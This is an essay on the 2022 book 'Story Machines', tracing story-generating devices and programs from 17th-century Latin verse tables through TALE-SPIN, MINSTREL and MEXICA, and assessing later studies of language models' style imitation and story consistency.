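# "Story Machines" (2022) by Mike Sharples and Rafael Pérez y Pérez

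## The book and its history of story-writing programs before neural networks

*Story Machines: How Computers Have Become Creative Writers* is a general-audience book about devices and programs that make up stories. Mike Sharples, emeritus professor of educational technology at the Open University in Britain, wrote it with Rafael Pérez y Pérez, a professor at the Universidad Autónoma Metropolitana in Mexico City who has led the Association for Computational Creativity. Routledge published the 180-page book in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared.

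Sharples's doctorate at Edinburgh, which he began in the late 1970s, was on computer tools that help children write. Later, at the University of Sussex, he recruited Pérez y Pérez as a doctoral student, whose project became MEXICA, a program that invents stories about the ancient inhabitants of Mexico. Sharples told Leon Furze, in *Interview with Mike Sharples*, that the two had agreed about twenty years earlier to write a book together but didn't get around to it until the pandemic lockdown. They could not decide which book to write, so they wrote two. The second, *An Introduction to Narrative Generators* (2023), is a technical text for computer science students.

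In *Story Machines*, Sharples and Pérez y Pérez ask how programs that write stories to entertain and persuade will affect society, and what people can learn about human creativity from studying how these programs work. The eleven chapters share three themes: language generators that compose coherent text, storyworlds with believable characters, and models of human storytellers. The early chapters cover people as "story machines", Latin verse, "automatic novel writers" and the shape of stories. Later chapters cover neural networks, storyworlds and the mind of a writer. The tenth shows readers how to build a story generator, and the last is titled "Capacity for empathy".

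### Latin verse from tables and clockwork

The oldest working device in this history is a booklet called *Artificial Versifying*. John Peter, a physician, published it in 1677 for people who did not know Latin but knew the alphabet and could count to nine. It contains six grids of jumbled letters. The user writes down any six digits from 1 to 9, one for each grid. Each digit sets the starting cell in its grid, and from there the user copies out every ninth letter until a black square marks the end of the word.

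In *English Versification for the Billion*, Berg, Koelling and Ryan (2021) work through the number 554165, which produces *turbida bella malis producunt pignora tantum*, "for the evil, messy wars create only promises". Each of the six jumbled grids is simply a list of nine words, and each digit picks a word from one grid, so the booklet can produce 9⁶ = 531,441 lines.

The lines are grammatical because the grids follow a fixed order: adjective, noun, adverb (or a short phrase such as "I think"), verb, noun, adjective. Latin makes this easier than English would. The nouns are neuter plurals, which have the same form as subject and as object, so any of them can be either. Peter also matched the rhythm of the words within each list, with two small exceptions, so that every line is a dactylic hexameter, the six-beat line of Homer and Virgil.

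John Clark, a printer and inventor from Somerset, turned the scheme into a machine, the Eureka. He worked on it for 13 years from 1832 and exhibited it in 1845 at the Egyptian Hall in London, where admission was one shilling. *John Clark's Latin Verse Machine* (Sharples, 2023), a paper that came out of the work on the book, describes the mechanism. Inside the cabinet are six wooden drums, one for each word of the line. Rows of stiff wires project from each drum. Each row spells a word, with one wire per letter, and the length of the wire encodes the letter. A weight-driven catch kicks the drums so that each spins by a different amount and stops at an arbitrary row. Then 47 wooden staves, each with the alphabet down its front, sink slowly onto the wires. A long wire stops a stave early, with a letter such as B in the viewing window, while a short wire lets it fall further, to V or X. After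 about a minute the audience could read a complete verse, such as *impia verba domi conjungunt crimina mala*, "wicked words at home connect evil crimes".

| Drum | Part of speech | Different words | Word in the example | Possible lines so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adjective | 15 | impia | 15 |
| 2 | noun | 16 | verba | 240 |
| 3 | adverb | 16 | domi | 3,840 |
| 4 | verb | 18 | conjungunt | 69,120 |
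| 5 | noun | 19 | crimina | 1,313,280 |
| 6 | adjective | 20 | mala | 26,265,600 |

So 104 words give more than 26 million verses. The machine would take about fifty years to show them all at one a minute, with somebody rewinding the weight after every fifth verse.

Clark held that each verse was "conceived in the mind of the machine" at the instant the drums stopped, before any letter appeared, and Sharples argues because of this theory that Clark was an early cognitive scientist. P. A. Nuttall objected in a letter to *The Athenaeum* that a schoolboy could get the same result by drawing slips of paper from six piles. Clark answered that the Eureka composed from separate letters and so could be extended much further. Nuttall was right about the output, since the drums already held whole words and the slow fall of the letters only made them look newly composed. But Clark had a point, because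 new wires would have given the machine a new vocabulary. The verses are gloomy and repetitive, they do not always make sense, and three of the words have syllables of the wrong length for the meter.

### Love letters and literary games

Christopher Strachey, a colleague of Alan Turing, applied the same principle to English in a program that wrote love letters on the Ferranti Mark I computer at the University of Manchester. ELMCIP's database entry *M.U.C. Love Letter Generator* dates the program to 1952, while the Science and Industry Museum's *can you code love* gives August 1953. According to Big Think, the program prints a salutation and then five sentences, choosing one of two patterns at random for each. The first pattern is "You are my" followed by an adjective and a noun. The second is "My [noun] [verb] your [noun]", with room for adjectives and an adverb. The letter closes with "Yours",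 an adverb and the signature M.U.C., for Manchester University Computer.

One letter that The Millions reprints contains the sentence "My affection curiously clings to your passionate wish." According to Columbia University Libraries, the program could produce around three hundred billion different letters from a vocabulary of only about 70 words. Strachey did not think highly of the letters themselves. The Poetry Foundation quotes his remark that "very little thought went into its devising", and he blamed the prose's peculiar flavor on *Roget's Thesaurus*, which supplied much of the vocabulary. He was interested in how much variety such a simple setup could produce.

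Writers had been playing similar games without machines. According to Furze, in *Story Machines by Mike Sharples and Rafael Pérez y Pérez*, the book covers the Dadaists, the Surrealists and Oulipo, a French group of writers and mathematicians, between Clark and the computer. The Dadaist Tristan Tzara's recipe for a poem was to cut up a newspaper article, shake the words in a bag and copy them out in the order they were drawn. Raymond Queneau of Oulipo wrote ten sonnets with interchangeable lines. With ten choices for each of fourteen lines, the reader can assemble 10¹⁴, or a hundred thousand billion, poems. Tzara left the order of the words to chance, whereas Queneau, like Peter and Clark, prepared the parts so that any combination would be grammatical.

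### Novel Writer: a murder at random

A program that tells a story, unlike one that generates love letters or lines of Latin verse, has to keep some record of its characters and of what has already happened. Sheldon Klein's Novel Writer, developed at the University of Wisconsin, was an early program that did this. *Automatic Novel Writing* (Klein, Aeschlimann and colleagues, 1973) describes a network whose nodes are people and things and whose labelled links are the relations among them. Rules with an adjustable amount of randomness change the network over the course of a simulated weekend, and a second set of rules turns the changes into English. The system produced a 2,100-word murder mystery in less than 19 seconds.

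Klein's group left little to chance. The handbook entry *Story Generator Algorithms* explains that they fixed the sequence of scenes in advance to follow a weekend party, and that the motive could only be greed, anger, jealousy or fear. The stories differed in who killed whom, with what and why, and in who found out. In *Off the Beaten Plot*, a 2026 survey of story generators, Montfort and Kusnick credit the program with showing that even a random plot with a few constraints can evoke a genre. They also consider it an odd flaw that the reader learns the murderer's identity in the middle of the story.

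The prose reads like a dump of the network. In the sample that Futility Closet's *Murder Ink* (2012) reprints, Lady Buxley is "wonderful" and "smart" in the first sentence, "ugly" and "oversexed" in the second. In *Story Generation After TALE-SPIN* (1981), the AI researcher Natalie Dehn argued that Klein's system was incapable in principle of understanding the stories it made up. The program had a working model of its world, but the model contained no explicit goals. Guests flirted, quarrelled and killed only because a rule fired.

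### TALE-SPIN: characters who want something

TALE-SPIN, which James Meehan built at Yale for a doctoral thesis, *The Metanovel* (1976), is based entirely on goals. The program uses planning, a standard technique in artificial intelligence. A planner starts with a description of the current state of the world, a goal, and a list of possible actions, each with its required conditions and effects. It then looks for a series of actions that leads from the current state to the goal.

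In *Story generation then and now*, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan divides TALE-SPIN's procedure into four steps. The program first sets up a small world of characters, objects and natural laws. It then gives a character a goal, such as getting rid of hunger, and works backward from the goal to a plan. Finally, it carries out the plan, changing the world as it goes, and the story is the record of those changes.

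In TALE-SPIN, if Joe Bear is hungry and wants to eat honey, he must first get some. To get it he has to go to it, and to do that he has to know where it is, so he must ask Irving Bird. Dehn explains that Joe can simply ask a favor if he considers Irving a friend, but feels obliged to offer something in return, such as a worm, if they are on cooler terms. Joe can also have false beliefs, and his plan fails if he thinks there is honey in a tree that has none. A separate program called Mumble put the events into words. According to the Electronic Literature Organization, Mumble was bare-bones because it had to fit into the little memory that TALE-SPIN left free.

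Characters in these stories act for reasons, which the program records, but many of the stories are dull. In one, John Bear is hungry, walks to some blueberries, takes them and is no longer hungry. Ryan has a good explanation of why this is boring. The plan simply works, so the reader has only one course of events to follow. When a plan fails, or one character deceives another, the reader has to keep both the intended events and the real ones in mind. TALE-SPIN could produce a version of Aesop's "The Fox and the Crow", which is all deception, but it had no way to select that story over the one about the blueberries.

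Readers remember the program mainly for its errors, which Meehan published as "mis-spun" tales. In the most famous, Henry Ant slips and falls into a river where his friend Bill Bird is sitting on the bank, and the story ends with "Gravity drowned." Meehan had implemented gravity as a character that moves things. The program put whoever moved an object in the same place as the object, so when gravity moved Henry into the river, it ended up there too. Unlike Henry, it had no friend to pull it out. In another tale, the crow eats the cheese before the fox can speak, because a rule made any character with food eat it. Meehan fixed that by making the crow not hungry. Each mistake exposed a piece of common sense that the program lacked because nobody had thought to write it into the rules.

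### Story grammars

TALE-SPIN builds a story up from its characters, and no part of the program plans the story as a whole. A story grammar starts with the overall structure. The idea goes back to the Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp, who found that fairy tales draw on a limited stock of events in a regular order, in which a villain does harm, a hero sets out, and eventually there is a wedding. A grammar turns such an order into rewriting rules. Just as a sentence can consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a story might consist of a setting, a problem, an attempt and an outcome. Further rules expand each part until only single events are left.

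The linguist Joseph Grimes had a story-writing program running in the early 1960s. New Savanna (2017) reprints an abstract that credits it as the first story generator to use a grammar and the first to use Propp's model. Much more is known about GESTER (1989), which draws on Lyn Pemberton's grammar of Old French epics. Montfort and Kusnick, who have reimplemented it, report that a GESTER story begins with a hero who either lacks a wife or wants to conquer a city, and that the grammar treats these two situations as interchangeable. A Christian man may pursue any Saracen woman, married or not, but a Saracen man may not pursue a Christian woman.

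A grammar like this guarantees that a story has all its parts in the right order, which TALE-SPIN could not do. But it also limits the program to a narrow range of stories. GESTER can write only Old French epics, and its rules include the genre's prejudices. An outline also doesn't specify how a character gets from one event to the next, so Imogen Casebourne's Grandmother (1996) used a grammar for the outline and a planner for the details. The transition between the two is noticeable in the text. The grammar supplies Emma's thirst for revenge on Rebekka, and the planner then sends Emma to look for her in Atlantis, although Rebekka is not there.

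### MINSTREL: new episodes from old

Scott Turner's MINSTREL (1993), which tells stories of King Arthur's knights, has goals for the author as well as for the characters. Each story has to illustrate a moral, such as "Deception is a weapon difficult to aim". Turner coded each moral by hand as a schema with empty slots, and the program fills the slots by reusing episodes from its memory, a method called case-based reasoning.

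When no stored episode fits, MINSTREL changes the problem into a similar one, recalls an episode that solves the changed problem, and adapts the solution to the original. Turner called these procedures Transform Recall Adapt Methods. In Montfort and Kusnick's example, the goal is to have a knight kill himself, but no stored episode shows this. MINSTREL has one episode in which a knight kills a troll and another in which a princess drinks a potion to make herself ill. It combines them by having the knight drink a lethal potion.

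Ryan follows the method through a whole story. MINSTREL picks the schema "Hasty Impulse Regretted", in which someone acts on a false belief, learns the truth and cannot undo the harm. Lancelot sees Andrea, whom he loves, kissing Frederick. He kills Frederick, then learns that he was her brother. To explain how Lancelot came upon the kiss, the program adapts an episode in which a man walking his dog runs into an old friend. It replaces the dog with a horse, which carries Lancelot into the woods. Later the program reuses the ride into the woods to explain how Lancelot first met Andrea, because it has nothing else in memory.

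That second ride shows how little the program had to work with. MINSTREL could tell about ten stories of half a page to a page, and some of its transformations produced nonsense. Ryan also raises the objection that a person who writes the morals and schemas in advance is the real author of the stories. This is largely true of the plot's overall shape but hardly true of the potion, which did not appear in that form in either of the episodes the program started from. MINSTREL also handles planning less well than TALE-SPIN. Lancelot never makes a plan to win Andrea and only reacts to what happens to him.

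### A computer-assisted novel

Also in 1993, Scott French published *Just This Once*, a novel in the style of Jacqueline Susann, the best-selling author of *Valley of the Dolls*. He had spent eight years developing an expert system (a program that encodes specialist knowledge as rules) to imitate her. Sharples told Furze that the novel was the first published book written with an AI assistant.

That depends on what counts as assistance. *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a collection of poems and prose attributed to a program called Racter, came out in 1984, billed as the first book ever written by a computer. Montfort and Kusnick reject the claim, and critics have denounced Racter for relying on custom templates and human editing. French's book was a whole novel, but French worked on it together with the program, so it is poor evidence of what the program could have written alone.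 The method was also very slow, taking eight years of work to imitate the style of one novelist.

### Storyworlds in games

Game designers took up Klein and Meehan's simulation approach but had their games narrate little of what happened. In *The Sims* (2000), characters move around a household satisfying needs modelled on psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, and players often see stories in the characters' actions. *Façade* (2003), by Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern, puts the player in a room with a quarrelling couple who respond, with voices and facial expressions, to whatever the player types. *Dwarf Fortress* (2006) generates a new world for each game and keeps a chronicle of it, with entries such as "The Submerged Quill was found in Glazedtwisted by the dwarf Thob Foughtclasped."

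An entry like that is no better written than the output of Novel Writer, yet *Dwarf Fortress* has a devoted following. In *Curating Simulated Storyworlds*, James Ryan (2018) asks why simulation has produced both some of the most successful games ever made and famous failures such as Novel Writer and TALE-SPIN. He argues that the raw record of a simulation almost never has the structure of a story, so somebody has to pick out the events that matter and connect them. Players of *The Sims* and *Dwarf Fortress* do this gladly, and many have written up their games as stories. Readers of Novel Writer and TALE-SPIN were given the raw record and were unwilling to do this work. The argument fits *Façade* less well, because Mateas and Stern had shaped the couple's quarrel as a drama before anyone played it.

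## MEXICA, the authors' own story program

Pérez y Pérez began his doctorate at Sussex in 1993, the year MINSTREL appeared. He admired that program, but he told the BJKS Podcast that he wanted an alternative to building stories from goals. Writers do sometimes work from goals, but some report that they start without knowing what will happen and that the story develops as they go. Goal-driven programs have no equivalent of this process. Sharples, his supervisor, was just finishing a theory of writing that included it.

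### Engagement and reflection

In *An Account of Writing as Creative Design*, Sharples (1996) describes writing as a cycle of two mental states. In engagement, one idea leads to the next, and the writer turns them into text without deliberately checking it. Daydreaming is the same process without the text. In reflection, the writer stops, rereads and judges the text, and plans what to write next. Sharples holds that the two states have to alternate because producing text takes up all of a person's working memory.

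Without constraints, engagement would produce rambling. The task, the genre and the writer's knowledge all limit which ideas come up, mostly without the writer noticing. During reflection, the writer can become aware of one of these constraints and change it. Sharples gives the example of an experienced writer who thought aloud while planning a story called "A Night at Luigi's". The writer began with the usual restaurant routine, in which a customer tastes the wine and sends it back if it is bad, but saw no story there. He then tried having good wine sent back, and finally had Luigi himself taste and reject it to impress his customers.

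The cycle can be as short as a sentence or as long as a whole draft. In an experiment by Luuk van Waes that Sharples cites, 40 people each wrote two short reports, and their behavior fell into five profiles. Some planned at length and then revised little, while "non-stop writers" hardly planned, paused or revised at all. Sharples explains the profiles as different rhythms of the same cycle. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute because almost any pattern of pauses fits some rhythm.

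The theory was also too general to program, because it describes one idea leading to another but does not specify what connects them. Pérez y Pérez connected them through the emotions and conflicts between characters. If a knight is in love with a princess, the program looks up what lovers have done in other stories.

### What the user supplies and what the program records

*MEXICA* (Pérez y Pérez and Sharples, 2001) describes the version of the program that came out of the 1999 thesis. This version is a plot generator that works with bare actions such as "princess cured jaguar knight" and replaces each with a ready-made sentence when the story is finished.

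The user writes two files. One is a dictionary of actions, each with its preconditions and consequences. For example, one character can attack another only if the attacker already feels hostility toward the victim, which the dictionary gives as −2. The attack makes the victim hate the attacker (−3) and puts the victim's life at risk. The entry also contains two alternative texts for the final story. In one, the attacker takes a dagger and jumps at the victim.

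The other file holds the previous stories, which are plots that the user considers well made. In one, a hunter kidnaps a princess, and a farmer who finds them by accident fights the hunter and is wounded. The hunter runs away, the princess doesn't cure the farmer, and he dies. MEXICA stores the emotional situations from each plot, without the characters' names, together with the actions that came next.

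While it builds a new story, the program keeps a separate story-world context for each character, which lists the emotional links and tensions that the character knows about. When something happens, the program updates the contexts of only the characters who are present. In Pérez y Pérez and Sharples's example, a farmer tries to kill a jaguar knight at the market, and the knight thrashes him. The princess arrives in time to see the beating but doesn't know about the attempted murder, so the story can continue with her punishing the knight.

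Tension arises when somebody is murdered, wounded, taken prisoner, or in danger of death or some other harm. It also arises when a character has clashing feelings about somebody, or when two characters love the same person. The program detects this rivalry by itself from the emotional links, and removes the tension if one of the rivals dies. Each kind of tension has a value between 0 and 50, which the user can change. The program records the level of tension after every action, so each story has a curve that can rise to a climax and fall again.

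### One cycle, step by step

The user chooses an opening action, its location and its characters. MEXICA applies the consequences, updates the contexts and starts engagement by searching its memory:

1. It looks for a stored situation identical to any character's current context.
2. If there is none, it accepts a stored situation that includes the whole context and something more, up to twice as many elements in all. A context in which two characters are in love can match a situation in which two characters are in love and one's life is at risk.
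3. If that fails, it simplifies the context by dropping emotions and tensions that don't involve the character, except for threats to anybody's life or health. Then it repeats steps 1 and 2.
4. If there is still no match, it drops all the emotional links as well, keeps the tensions, and repeats steps 1 and 2 once more.

When the program finds a match, it retrieves all the actions that followed such a situation in the previous stories. It filters out unsuitable actions, including any that would leave every character's context unchanged, because the same context could then retrieve the same action forever. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, assigns characters to perform it, and searches again with the new contexts. The looser matches help it avoid copying, since they let it use an action in a situation where no previous story had used it.

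MEXICA switches to reflection after three actions, a number the user can change. It also switches if it reaches an impasse, where nothing in memory matches or the filters have removed every option. To get past an impasse, it finds a previous story that contains the latest action and copies what followed that action.

Reflection also repairs the plot, because engagement ignores preconditions. Emily Short gives an example in a review on emshort.blog (2018). A lady injures a princess, the princess runs away to the volcano, and the lady kills her. The two must be in the same place for the killing, so the program inserts an action in which the lady follows the princess. An inserted action can have unmet preconditions of its own, so one repair may lead to several more.

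Next, the program compares the story with the previous ones. If the plot is too similar to one of them, it bars the most common actions, and if the plot amounts to a copy, it allows only the rarest. It also compares the tension curves. For example, if a princess has gone to the market, bought a blanket and met a knight, the tension has not risen as it does in most of the previous stories, so the program sets a guideline to increase it. In the next round of engagement, the filters would remove an action in which the princess goes home for a nap but allow one in which an enemy kidnaps her.

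The story ends when every character is dead, when the program cannot get past an impasse, or when the plot reaches its maximum length. A final pass then adds motives. If a princess has cured a wounded knight, for instance, the program may insert a sentence about her duty to save him. So the program can add a character's goal after choosing the action that the goal explains.

MEXICA's reflection is limited. It mainly adds missing actions and restricts what can come next. As emshort.blog points out, a human author revising a plot may also discard actions, move them, or change the characters' motives to make a later action seem inevitable. MEXICA has nothing like the reversal that produced the story about Luigi's wine.

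### The eagle knight and the lady

Montfort and Pérez y Pérez (2023), in *Computational Models for Understanding Narrative*, trace how a more recent version of the program made up a short plot:

| Action | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The eagle knight kidnaps the lady | The user |
| The lady insults the knight | Engagement |
| The knight wounds the lady | Engagement |
| The lady attacks the knight | Engagement |
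| The lady injures the knight | Reflection, to get past an impasse |
| The lady cures herself with a potion | Ending, to resolve her injury |
| The knight cures himself with plants | Ending, to resolve his injury |
| The knight leaves for Texcoco lake | Ending, to separate the enemies |
| The lady escapes | Ending, to resolve her captivity |

After the lady injured the knight, the program still found no match in memory, so it stopped extending the plot and resolved the open conflicts. The result is coherent but perfunctory. The printed version opens with the knight taking the lady hostage "as part of a conspiracy" and planning to kill her, but nothing comes of either. Both the conspiracy and the plan seem to come from the ready-made sentence, since the user's action was only a kidnapping.

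According to the University of Bergen's *Rafael Pérez Y Pérez* page, a later version called MEXICA-reviewer evaluates the novelty, coherence and interest of the program's own stories. Its report on this story lists two faults. The beginning is too abrupt, since it starts with a kidnapping instead of building up to one, and a character interacts with himself unconvincingly when the eagle knight "cured the eagle knight". But the report also includes the line "This story is wonderful!" and a score of 95 out of 100. The criteria are mostly the ones that guided the program as it built the plot, so a high score shows that the plot meets them but gives very little indication of whether anyone would enjoy the story.

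### How readers rated the stories

Pérez y Pérez and Sharples had tested the program's stories on human readers much earlier. Fifty people from twelve countries filled in an internet questionnaire, rating seven stories from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on five scales. MEXICA produced four of the stories, two with reflection switched on and two with it off. For one story in each pair, the program had to keep the tension low. The other three stories were by MINSTREL, GESTER, and a person who wrote in the same bare style as MEXICA.

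| Story | Flow and coherence | Structure | Content | Suspense | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEXICA, full program | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Human | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| MINSTREL | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| MEXICA, full program, low tension | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| MEXICA, engagement only | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| MEXICA, engagement only, low tension | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
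| GESTER | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The full program's story scored highest on every scale, tying with the human-written story on structure and suspense. In it, a princess loves a jaguar knight who kidnaps an artist for ransom. Torn between her love and her horror at the crime, she attacks the knight, is wounded, frees the artist and dies. In the full program's low-tension story, a tree falls on the knight, the princess cures him, and he rewards her with cacao beans and quetzal feathers.

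Some of the differences fit the program's design. The story made without reflection, the stage in which the program fills gaps in the plot, scored 2.2 for flow, against 3.8 for the full program. The full program's story scored 3.8 for suspense, but only 2.3 when tension was kept low. With reflection off, however, low tension made little difference to suspense, and the low-tension story scored higher for flow.

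Each condition had only one story, so the effect of the program's settings cannot be separated from chance differences between plots. The paper gives averages but no measure of how much readers disagreed. The readers were unusually well educated, as 92% were graduates and 68% had postgraduate degrees. The human author also wrote under a severe handicap. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples themselves say that the results do not show MEXICA to be a better writer than a person, and suggest that the human may have been worse at this rather contrived task.

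### What a story program can test

Pérez y Pérez didn't build MEXICA mainly to produce good stories. He points out in *Can a computer tell a good story?* that researchers can't look inside a person's brain to see how it creates a story, but they can analyze in detail what happens inside a computer while it generates one. In MEXICA they can trace every action to the step that added it. He told Fitch, in *The Computational and the Cognitive-Social*, that this would also help find the source of a harmful bias in the stories. Users can rewrite the actions and previous stories, adjust more than 20 parameters, or switch off whole parts of the program, as in the 2001 evaluation. They can also change how often MEXICA reflects, which gives it different writing rhythms, rather like those van Waes found in people.

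Montfort and Pérez y Pérez argue that programming a theory tests it. A theory in words can leave out steps that a program needs in order to run. If programmers have to invent something to make the program work, the theory was probably underspecified at that point. This happened with Sharples's account, which did not specify how one idea leads to another. I think this is the strongest argument for the method, because it holds even if the program's stories are bad.

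The evidence from the stories is harder to interpret. If the program writes acceptable plots, the theory describes one way of producing them, but people may do it differently. If the plots are poor, the fault may lie in the parts that Pérez y Pérez had to invent, such as the tension values, and not in Sharples's account. The program also leaves out much of that account, including the notes, tools and surroundings that Sharples considers essential to writing. Pérez y Pérez and Sharples describe the program as a way to explore a theory of writing, deny that it models a human writer, and add that words such as "reflection" do not imply that the computer is self-aware.

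Pérez y Pérez goes further in his popular article, writing that if a program ever matches the best writers, "we will know we really do understand how humans do it". That does not follow, because a program could write well by a method quite unlike a person's, as a large language model may do.

MEXICA does support a narrower claim about plots. Montfort and Pérez y Pérez say that earlier programs relied on story structures their designers had defined in advance, whereas MEXICA showed that emotions and conflicts can link actions coherently, one at a time, without any character having a goal. This is true of engagement. But the program takes its possible actions from complete plots written by people, and during reflection it compares its own story's tension curve with theirs. Pérez y Pérez also told Fitch that MEXICA always uses an introduction, a developing conflict, a climax and a resolution.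 So although the program has no fixed outline, much of its structure still comes from people.

### MEXICA-impro: two programs, one plot

A single copy of MEXICA draws on only one set of previous stories. In *MEXICA-Impro* (2010), Pérez y Pérez, Negrete and colleagues describe a version in which two copies, a leader and a follower, take turns adding to a plot, with one cycle of engagement and reflection per turn. Both used the same dictionary of actions, but the leader had seven previous stories and the follower six, and the two sets were only partly similar.

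In their example, the user supplied the opening action, in which a princess cured a jaguar knight. The leader added that an enemy kidnapped and attacked her and that the knight went looking for the enemy. It then had to explain why the knight had needed a cure, so it worked backward through a chain of preconditions. A hunter had wounded the knight because the knight had exiled him for trying to hug and kiss him. The follower added that the knight had an accident, the enemy decided to sacrifice him, and the hunter found him by chance. The leader then had the hunter kill the knight, and the follower had the hunter kill himself.

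Pérez y Pérez and colleagues then checked whether either copy could have written this story alone. They had the leader repeat its first turn and continue alone. It reached an impasse, had the knight take the enemy prisoner, and stopped. The follower could not even reproduce the beginning, because nothing in its memory led from a cure to a kidnapping. The plot therefore depended on both sets of stories, though this is only one example. The hunter's surprising return was also largely a result of failure, since both copies had run out of matches in memory and the last three actions were all attempts to get past an impasse.

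The 2010 paper left open how much the two sets of stories should overlap, and Montfort and Pérez y Pérez report the answer from later work. Copies with very similar knowledge continue each other's plots easily but produce little that is new. Copies with very different knowledge struggle to continue at all, and any plot they finish may be hard to make sense of. The best results come from copies whose knowledge is only somewhat similar. The copies add each finished plot to their memories, where it is most useful if it is new but still connects with what they already have. Montfort and Pérez y Pérez suggest that human co-writers may need a similar balance, but they have tested this only on copies of MEXICA.

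## What the book says about GPT-3, and how its claims have held up

Sharples and Pérez y Pérez devote a chapter, "The program that swallowed the internet", to large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They discuss GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

### How a language model continues a text

Montfort and Pérez y Pérez explain such models by comparing them with a Markov chain, a much simpler text generator. A typical student program of this kind reads one book and records which words follow which. It then generates text by picking each new word from those that followed the previous word in the book. If "jaguar" is followed by "knight" nine times and by "skin" once, the program will usually write "knight" after "jaguar". Neighboring words fit together, but the text soon wanders because each choice depends only on the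 previous word.

GPT-3 also works from the probabilities of possible next words, but it considers up to 2,049 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about four single-spaced pages. It learned from the equivalent of immense libraries. It can continue a passage that nobody has written before, whereas a Markov chain cannot continue a sequence that is not in its book. When a setting called temperature is zero, GPT-3 always continues the same text in the same way. Higher values produce more unusual words.

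This is enough to produce text that reads as a story. Montfort's *Generating Reports Fiction and Text that Sounds Good* gives the example of "Once upon a time, a princess". People almost always continue those words as a fairy tale, so a language model does too.

### What the authors said about the models

According to Furze's review, the book attributes many of the problems of AI writers to three weaknesses: they cannot correct themselves, they drift off topic, and they lack the self-awareness that revision and continuity require.

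In his 2022 interview with Furze, Sharples called the new models "expert wordsmiths" that can imitate any style, unlike Scott French's program. But he said they have no internal model of how the world works, don't represent causality, and can't reflect on their own writing. When he asked for an academic article, he got a plausible text with made-up studies and references. He pointed out that nobody had designed the models to be accurate.

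Pérez y Pérez made similar points on the BJKS Podcast, shortly after ChatGPT appeared, and added an argument about culture. In Mexico, young men of his father's generation serenaded women they loved. A Norwegian woman told him she would just laugh if anybody did that to her. A story program needs both facts, and he did not think it could get such knowledge from linguistic data alone. I don't find this example convincing, because people also write about their customs, and a model could learn from those descriptions, including his.

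Otherwise this was a fair description of GPT-3. Text more than four pages back could not affect what it wrote. Furze found that AI essays on *Pride and Prejudice* began plausibly but after a few hundred words started analyzing characters who are not in the novel. When he had a commercial writing tool introduce his review of *Story Machines*, it invented a subtitle and described the book as a virtual reality experience.

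The limit on length soon disappeared. Montfort and Pérez y Pérez note that GPT-4, released in 2023, could take in the whole of *The Old Man and the Sea*. Invented references are a separate problem, which studies of fiction do not measure. Researchers still guard against them. For example, Wan and Chen (2026) state in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that they used AI to find literature and checked every reference it suggested.

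### Imitating a style

Sharples's praise for the models as imitators was premature. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs with three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and the models produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. Readers chose between a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. They included 516 college-educated general readers and the 28 writers, who served as expert readers but never judged their own passages.

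At first the models worked from instructions and a few examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (continued its training) on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table gives the odds of readers choosing the AI passage over the human one. A value of 1 means no preference, and higher values favor AI.

| Readers | Prompted, style | Prompted, quality | Fine-tuned, style | Fine-tuned, quality |
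|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.16 | 0.13 | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | 1.06 | 1.82 | 16.65 | 5.42 |

The experts strongly preferred human passages to the AI's prompted imitations, but after fine-tuning they preferred the AI passages, by a wide margin for style and a narrower one for quality. General readers preferred the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, although they hardly agreed with one another about individual passages. Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author.

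*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that experts chose the human passage 82.7% of the time against prompted models, but the AI passage 62% of the time after fine-tuning. The study has the same design, with 28 writers and 50 authors, so it is hardly independent confirmation. Its new evidence comes from interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned they had preferred AI passages. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise.

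The "wordsmith" claim is therefore better supported now than when Sharples made it. But the experiment tested how well the models could write a scene whose content the prompts had already specified in detail, and 450 words leave little room for a plot.

### Keeping a story consistent

A program with no model of the world should contradict itself more as a story gets longer. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Language models wrote the stories, and another model, o4-mini, checked them for contradictions and had to quote the conflicting passages. In one story, a patient is called Michael Johnson in his medical file and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

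The judge found an average of 0.09 contradictions per story for both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, but GPT-5's stories were about 9,000 words long and GPT-4o's were only about 1,200. Per 10,000 words, the rates were 0.11 for GPT-5, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.71 for GPT-4o and 3.66 for the weakest system. Most errors were in factual details or the timeline.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. Wan and Chen took 100 prompts from the same benchmark but used a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found about eight contradictions per 10,000 words in stories that GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, had written in one go. The scores are useful for comparing systems under the same judge, but they don't measure how many mistakes a careful human reader would find.

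Even at the higher rate, these stories are far more consistent than anything GPT-3 could have produced at that length. A model probably could not do this without some internal record of who is where and what has happened. Sharples's claim that the models have no representation of the world is no longer credible in its strong form, but counting contradictions cannot settle whether they understand causes as people do.

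### Joining symbolic records to language models

Sharples told Furze that researchers were trying to combine the new language models with symbolic programs, whose rules and records people can read and change, but that it would take some time. On the BJKS Podcast, Pérez y Pérez predicted that combining the two would be the next step over the following five to ten years, but he thought it would not be enough and that the field needed something new. He also could not see how to use MEXICA's emotional links and conflicts in a system based on a neural network.

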